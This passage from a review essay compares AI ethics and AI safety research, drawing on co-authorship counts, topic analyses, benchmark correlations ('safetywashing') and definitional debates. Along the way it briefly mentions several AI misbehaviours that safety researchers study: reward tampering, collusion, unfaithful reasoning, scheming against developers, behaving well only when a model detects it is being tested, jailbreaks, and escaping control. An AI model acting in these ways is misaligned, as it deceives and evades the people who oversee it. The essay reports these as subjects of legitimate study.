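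Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact. The 2016 safety agenda cited six papers on fairness, but none of those citations would have counted as a link. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship because a citation can mean many things, and they acknowledge that their results don't rule out an exchange of ideas.

### A narrower definition of safety

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. They counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and put most other work on robustness and explainability in a separate class. They found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, whereas Roytburg and Miller had found nearly equal numbers. The two studies used slightly different conferences, but Silva and Oduro checked their labels against the earlier ones and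 found close agreement on ethics. Their safety class was smaller because it left out much of the robustness and explainability work.

By this definition, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent), with much of the growth coming after 2023. In 2025 it was just ahead of ethics, which had stayed between 5 and 7 percent throughout.

Safety and ethics researchers mostly publish at the same conferences. About 97 percent of safety papers and 66 percent of ethics papers appeared at general machine learning or language-processing conferences, so separate venues can't be the whole reason the two groups seldom write together. However, the three specialist ethics conferences that Silva and Oduro studied published only 63 safety papers in six years.

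The two groups also describe harm differently. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. The counting rules exaggerate this difference because catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people, so a paper about stopping a chatbot from helping to make a biological weapon could count as mentioning no such harm. But the share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people or groups barely changed as the field grew, and only 9 percent used any of the vocabulary of ethics research.

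Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to know how researchers treat racism, especially against Black people. Of the 254 papers they found that focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety. They defined their categories so that most work on social bias counted as ethics, which partly explains why so few "safety" papers deal with race. But they coded the papers' vocabulary separately, so the definitions can't explain why only three used safety terms.

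Some of these papers studied the side effects of safety measures and found that toxicity filters, and in one case alignment training, harmed racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The papers presented this as an ethical problem, but it is also evidence that the safety measures were faulty.

### What each side studies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared papers' subjects instead of their co-authors. One of them used the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers to assign each paper up to three categories from long lists of risks and remedies.

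Some concerns appeared almost entirely in one community's research. Ethics researchers studied people who can't challenge an automated decision, software that manages workers, the collection of data without consent and the unequal distribution of AI's environmental harms. Safety researchers studied tampering with an agent's rewards, dangerous exploration, systems that improve themselves, agents that collude and models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer. Their remedies also differed. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in designing a system, while safety researchers almost never did this and did little to measure or reduce bias.

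Both communities worried about unexplained models, poor benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented training data, distribution shift and malicious use. The table shows how their interests differed within four of these subjects.

| Shared concern | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Helping people understand decisions and hold someone to account | Helping researchers monitor and control a model |
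| Benchmarks | Whether tests capture fair outcomes | Whether tests capture robustness, misuse and dangerous abilities |
| Governance | Who is liable for harm | Whether a system stays reliable throughout its use |
| Training data | Where data came from and whether its use was legal | What models memorize and how they generalize |

The explanations row reflects the same division as the 2021 safety agenda, which called for transparency for a model's operators rather than for people refused a loan. The two communities have adopted each other's tools more readily than each other's aims. Some ethics researchers now use autoencoders and related methods to look for bias inside models, while many safety researchers use saliency maps and other post-hoc explanations.

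Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the two literatures were growing more alike. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is generally higher for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between ethics and safety papers rose over the years, mainly because safety papers moved toward the typical ethics paper.

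That is weak evidence that the researchers were learning from each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. Both groups had also turned to language models. An early paper on altered photographs had few words in common with one on loans, but papers on jailbreaks and on stereotypes in chatbots share many, even if neither team has read the other's work.

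The choice of papers probably also made the two sides look more different than they are. The ethics set contained everything from FAccT and AIES. By Silva and Oduro's count, about two thirds of ethics papers appear at general conferences, so the comparison left out most of the ethics research that technical audiences see. A new fairness algorithm presented at ICML would be missing unless it came from one of the sources used for the safety set.

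Those sources included MIRI and Redwood Research but also Google Research, Meta and Mila, which do a lot of ordinary machine learning. This helps explain why robustness was the most common remedy in the safety papers, and why the list of safety risks included mislabeled data and badly chosen training settings, which concern anyone who trains a model. Here too, the "safety" category already included much of trustworthy machine learning before the comparison began.

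The three studies treated the main subjects of trustworthy machine learning as follows.

| Study | How it sorted papers | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Gap!* | Keywords | Safety | Ethics |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Conference, laboratory or researcher | Depends on the source | Depends on the source |
| Silva and Oduro | Language models following written definitions | Separate class, unless about highly capable systems | Ethics, with rare exceptions |

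None of these studies directly compares alignment researchers with robustness researchers. A study that did so would have to separate alignment, robustness, explainability, fairness and privacy, then count the links between each pair. Silva and Oduro come closest with their classes, but they did not study co-authorship.

### How connected is AI safety itself?

Social science PhD students at Columbia University mapped only the safety community in *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post. They hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95 percent of the authors belonged to one connected network.

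People who had worked at more than one institution made up less than a tenth of the authors in the co-authorship network, but over 60 percent of the quarter who most often lay on the shortest chains between others. Most had changed jobs in mid-career, often between universities and companies, as several robustness researchers did when they joined AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central to the network because the companies' researchers wrote more with their own colleagues.

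The students compared the field to a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power but keep their independence. Their evidence depends on their selection of papers, which drew on forums, reading lists and a textbook to capture what insiders regard as the essential works. Readers objected that 200 papers was too few, since MATS, the training program for alignment researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers by itself. Universities may also look more central than they are, because fellows in such programs may give their university as their affiliation.

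The network suggests that alignment research is no longer done by a small group outside universities, as it largely was when MIRI published its first agenda. The network includes no ethics papers, so it can't show whether safety research is isolated from ethics research.

### Have the programs absorbed each other's subjects?

Researchers who test language models for trustworthiness now study much of what alignment researchers study. A 2023 survey by Yang Liu and colleagues presented its list of trustworthiness criteria as a guide to evaluating alignment. According to *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, the criteria were reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, adherence to social norms, and robustness. The list still includes the original themes of trustworthy machine learning, but it also covers jailbreaks and other misuse.

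Benchmarks from the same period covered similar topics. DecodingTrust (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for toxicity, stereotypes, fairness, privacy, machine ethics and three kinds of robustness. TrustLLM (2024) covered truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, with tests for jailbreaks and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. These benchmarks include several of the failures that alignment researchers study, but they score only what a model does when tested. They therefore don't address alignment's most distinctive worry, that a model may behave well because it can tell that it is being tested.

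Safety researchers have made robustness almost entirely part of their field. Silva and Oduro based their categories of safety research on published agendas, including one from Anthropic. Even under their narrow definition, 422 papers were mainly about red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and another 127 about adversarial robustness. Together these were a quarter of all safety papers. Interpretability made up 35 percent.

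By contrast, only 28 papers dealt mainly with scheming and deception, dangerous abilities, biological risks or the control of untrustworthy models. Many papers on these subjects come out as preprints or company reports, so the total across all outlets is higher. Still, most of what counts as AI safety at the main conferences would look familiar to a researcher in robustness or explainability.

Safety researchers have not taken up fairness in the same way. One of Silva and Oduro's safety categories, "harm and trustworthiness evaluations", explicitly included biased and unfair outputs, but none of its 91 papers dealt with race in any depth. The TrustNLP workshop presents papers on fairness, robustness and truthfulness together, but people who call their work safety seldom study fairness.

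At the ethics conferences, "trustworthiness" means something different again. For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Siddharth Mehrotra and colleagues found 241 articles from FAccT and AIES that used the word, and studied the 43 that had something substantial to add about it. They checked these for the qualities listed in an international standard on trustworthiness. Transparency came up in 21 articles, accountability and explainability in 12 each, robustness and security in four each, and safety in three. Transparency was also the value the articles most often hoped to promote, followed by fairness and accountability.

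The sample is small, and many articles on discrimination or audits never use the word "trustworthiness". But the difference from the language-model benchmarks is large. Researchers at the ethics conferences usually study whether people have good reason to trust a system and the institution behind it, often through interviews, surveys and experiments with users. Benchmark researchers measure how often a model gives a bad answer.

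Mehrotra and colleagues criticized their own community's research. Of the 43 articles they reviewed, 34 did not explicitly check whether their measures of trustworthiness were valid. They also questioned whether it makes sense to study a system's trustworthiness without studying its safety, since European law and the main technical standards treat safety as part of trustworthiness. They wanted safety research to consider the people and organizations around a system. Very few of the papers that Silva and Oduro classified as safety research do this, and less than 1 percent used evidence from systems in actual use.

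## What do the two sides hold against each other?

AI ethics researchers object that alignment research neglects institutions, distracts from the harm AI already does, and comes from a closed group. Experiments have found little sign that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms. Alignment researchers object that some faults disappear as models improve, that studying small classifiers reveals little about powerful agents, and that demands for justice are hard to turn into training or tests. Some faults do disappear as models improve, but others don't, including several that matter to both sides.

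The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI safety for a year. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts that he had until then thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but soon learned that the two communities "despise each other". The quarrel became more public in March 2023, when a letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Critics in AI ethics replied that the letter put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). That article omits some of its references to protect individuals, which suggests how bitter the argument had become.

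### Accidents and institutions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of its problems with real cases. They argued that a list of technical problems leaves out much of what makes AI dangerous, because investigators of real accidents often blame how people and organizations used the system.

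In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software did not recognize a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on their test drivers but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally in Florida after failing to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over but relied too heavily on the automation. The car monitored the driver's use of the steering wheel, but the safety board found that this was not an effective way to keep drivers engaged. Raji and Dobbe pointed out that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so they should have expected technical failures.

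Their third case is weaker. A cancer center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise doctors. Privacy laws kept it from being trained on patients' records, so it was trained on guidelines and journal articles instead. According to Raji and Dobbe, a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer on evidence from 55 patients, only four of whom had that disease. They wrote that Watson could not adapt to the change and that the program shut down as a result. But they date the drug to 2018, and the article they cite for the shutdown appeared in 2017.

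They also questioned the assumption that designers mean well. Netflix's contest to improve its recommendations exposed subscribers' private records, and the law let those subscribers sue. People whom a company harms in other ways, such as by encouraging screen addiction, may have no such protection.

Defenders of the 2016 agenda can reply that accidents have several causes, and that removing one is often enough to prevent them. A car that recognized the pedestrian would not have needed an attentive driver. Amodei and colleagues were also listing problems for machine learning researchers to solve, and they named policy as a related subject. But this only partly answers the objection, because the safeguard that failed in both crashes was a human supervisor, and alignment researchers also rely on people to supervise AI systems and interrupt them. If a method works only when the supervisor is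 paying attention, it depends on the institution that employs the supervisor.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies direct public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to do the same with legislation.
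2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from that harm.

They found little evidence for the first premise. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and civil society figures. The second premise is also doubtful, since extra investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Co-author Risto Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so this assessment does not come from a neutral party.

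*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks, others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all the items in the style of one newspaper so that only the content would differ.

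Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently change their views of immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This would fit the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, but the result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A larger experiment found no such drop, and every group in it considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

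This is good evidence about how concerned people are after reading a few headlines, but critics also worry about funding and laws, where the record is mixed. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with about $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. However, three of the four roundtables on risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November concerned subjects related to existential risk. Nobody knows what these funders and governments would have done if extinction had not been in the news.

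Bristow and colleagues make a more cautious version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss. They note that warnings of extinction can help AI companies even if the danger is real. The warnings make the companies' products sound powerful, help them recruit, and may bring regulations that small competitors can't afford. Some ethics researchers mainly want the other side to admit this, which should be fairly easy because it would not affect the case for studying the danger.

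### A closed circle

AI safety researchers often share friends, funders and forums, and people who do tend to confirm one another's beliefs. Critics conclude that companies and governments give the field's claims more weight than they deserve.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues supplied much of the description behind this argument in "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024). They studied online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, these activities unite people drawn to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. A notice from Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where Ahmed worked, adds that members are guaranteed continued influence because they have spread through companies, universities and policy organizations.

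Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives examples of how closed the field can be. Even people who work on alignment professionally must earn existing members' trust before they can join the Alignment Forum. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, so this criticism comes from within the AI safety community.

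The article also cites a warning that researchers studying "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, may read too much into ambiguous results, as researchers who taught sign language to apes did 50 years ago. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the scheming papers, and many of them already expected such behavior. Insularity may also explain why interpretability researchers have rediscovered older methods.

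Safety researchers mostly defend their publishing habits by arguing that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. Conference review also has faults, and one large conference has condemned reviewers for having ChatGPT do their reviews. The safety researchers' isolation was also partly the choice of other academics, most of whom considered the subject "very fringe" until recently.

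Speed is a reason to publish on a forum, but it doesn't make the findings more reliable. A stronger reply is that a claim's origin doesn't decide whether it is true. Some critics trace the whole field to eugenics and related ideologies, but Bristow and colleagues point out that even leading proponents of that view are unsure how many AI developers hold those beliefs. Insularity is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the experiments rather than reject the results unchecked.

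### Which faults go away by themselves?

The first complaint from the alignment side is that researchers should not spend their limited time on faults that shrink as AI models become more capable each year. For bias, the argument is that a capable enough model understands what racism is and will avoid it if told to. Deep Ganguli's 2023 experiments, in which large models became less biased when asked, give this some support.

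In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured which faults shrink as chatbots become more capable. They combined each of 26 chatbots' results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between chatbots as possible, which was about 71 percent.

Next they ranked the chatbots by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

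| Desired property | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Handling text written to fool older models | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
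| Stating confidence accurately | RMS calibration error | 0.20 (with accuracy) |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when evidence is missing | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

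Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they examined mostly measured general ability. A company could do well on those tests by training a larger model and then present the result as progress in safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

The results are a problem for alignment researchers who raise this objection to fairness research. As models became more capable, bias did not reliably go away, while scores on two tests that alignment researchers use, one for human preferences and one for oversight, rose steeply. Co-author Dan Hendrycks had led the 2021 safety agenda, so this criticism also came from within AI safety.

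The choice of test matters as much as the choice of subject. BBQ's second set of questions includes the missing fact, so it largely tests reading. Its correlation with capability was 0.77, yet Google DeepMind and others reported it as a measure of safety. For calibration, which means stating confidence accurately, a common measure called the Brier score can be split into two parts:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

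This version applies to a model that is equally confident in every answer. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 90 percent of the time but always gives its confidence as 80 percent scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. One that is right 60 percent of the time and always gives its confidence as 60 percent scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The first model gets the better score, although only the second model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues therefore preferred to measure only the first part of the score.

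Their chatbots are now old, and some were very small. A correlation across different companies' products also can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of each company's safety training. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. But newer evidence on jailbreaks points the same way. Some models have become harder to jailbreak, which the UK AI Security Institute attributes mostly to companies' efforts, not to greater capability.

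### What can small classifiers teach?

Alignment researchers worry most about failures in agents that can make plans and detect when they are being tested. A model that scores loan applications can do neither, so research on loan models and image classifiers may reveal little about the systems that matter most to these researchers. Redwood's injury classifier is an example, since its failures were often simple misreadings of a sentence.

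However, some lessons from small models have carried over. Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in image classifiers and chatbots. More accurate classifiers did better on naturally confusing photographs (a correlation of 0.98), and more capable chatbots did better on old trick questions. But more capable models in either group were no better at resisting gradient-based attacks (correlations of −0.42 for images and −0.28 for text). Calibration behaved similarly in both groups. Anthropic's defense against jailbreaks also includes a linear classifier.

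These parallels concern models that label a picture or answer a question, so they don't show that an agent with an unwanted goal will behave like a classifier that makes mistakes. The objection is strongest for deception and planning, and fairly weak for attacks and calibration.

Much alignment research has the same problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that experiments on today's models help with future ones only if the two are similar enough. If two teams ran nearly the same experiment and only one described it as preparation for future systems, that description would not be evidence that the result will carry over.

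### Demands for justice

Engineers can train or test a model only for properties they can recognize in its behavior. Accountability, a right of appeal and a fair distribution of power are mostly features of institutions, so even reasonable demands for them give engineers little to train or test for.

Some philosophical work supports the premises. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that accountability chiefly aims at justice for people already harmed rather than at preventing future harm. An explanation that helps someone challenge a refused loan may not improve the lender's model. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can measure fairness.

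Training a model is only one way to change how AI affects people. Accident investigators established that Uber had a poor safety culture without a formula for measuring it, and a court can count how many appeals succeed. Alignment researchers also work toward goals that nobody has formally defined. Paul Christiano, for example, had no such definition of the catastrophes he wanted to rule out.

The phrase "human preferences" obscures similar difficulties. Bristow and colleagues note that what people say they want, what they choose and what is good for them can differ. People who have long been disadvantaged may learn to expect little, so a system that gives them what they ask for could still treat them badly. The objection is a fair argument for dividing the work between engineers and others, but it isn't evidence that justice is less important or that the engineers' part can succeed without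 the rest.

### Who gets to use the word "safety"?

What gets called "AI safety" affects who gets grants, who advises governments and what students read. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. This definition includes work to stop a hiring model from discriminating as well as work to stop an agent from escaping control. It would exclude some research on fairness, power and accountability, because that research doesn't aim to reduce harm.

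They compare this definition with two narrower ones, one that limits the field to catastrophes and another that limits it to the methods of safety engineering. They argue that a good definition should explain why typical safety projects belong together and should help reduce harm.

A definition based on catastrophe does badly on the first test, because most research on robustness and interpretability uses current models and would be much the same whatever harm it was meant to prevent. Language models also produce hate speech and bomb instructions for the same reason: their training text contained such material. An engineering definition would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

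For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community organized around each definition. A community that considers every project on its merits can choose whatever reduces harm most, while one that automatically favors engineering or work on catastrophes will sometimes pass over a better project. They conclude that the two groups of researchers should share conferences and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

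One worry is that research on catastrophes would lose out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm, though they suspect it would not. This reply assumes that people can agree on the merits. If half of a grant committee thinks uncontrollable AI is likely and the other half thinks it is impossible, the two halves will rank the same proposals differently. A separate field lets the first group do its work without convincing the second. That is probably the best argument for a narrow meaning, and it applies equally to fairness researchers who don't want to depend on the approval of people worried about extinction.

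Ren and colleagues have a different reason for narrowing the term "safety". More capable models have fewer accidents, so under a broad definition almost any improvement could count as safety research. They would limit the term to goals that researchers can separate from general capability by measurement. Their definition would still include much research on bias but exclude some work now called alignment.

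Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a narrow definition of safety would let companies talk about distant catastrophes while resisting useful regulation. Ren and colleagues fear that a vague one lets companies present ordinary product improvements as safety. A company could do both, so people still need to check what it has done, whichever definition they use.

### Facts and values

Bristow and colleagues reject the idea of two opposing camps. People on both sides often think that technology companies neglect ethics, and they support many of the same rules. They also fear that design flaws will be harder to fix later. Many others, such as open-source developers and people who want AI to advance faster, fit neither camp. People on the political left and right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously.

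The two sides have one large disagreement about facts. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. The two sides also disagree about values. Alignment research tends toward utilitarian aims, such as protecting as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics research tends to give priority to people who are already badly off.

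Much of the quarrel would disappear if the two sides agreed on the facts. If everyone knew that uncontrollable agents were impossible, a utilitarian would have no reason to study them. If everyone expected such agents to kill people within ten years, someone who cares most about the poor would want to stop them too. Values would matter most at probabilities in between, such as one in a thousand, where someone who counts future generations fully might still put preventing extinction first, while someone who puts today's worst-off people first might not.

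Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest starting with problems both sides already study, through joint attempts to break a system or workshops where opponents argue directly. They deliberately left the reconciliation of moral views to others. Bristow and colleagues want researchers to test disputed claims wherever possible, and the headline experiments did this for one part of the distraction argument. No survey can measure the chance that an AI system will escape human control, so for questions like that, Bristow and colleagues recommend that opponents work together to find testable assumptions they disagree about.
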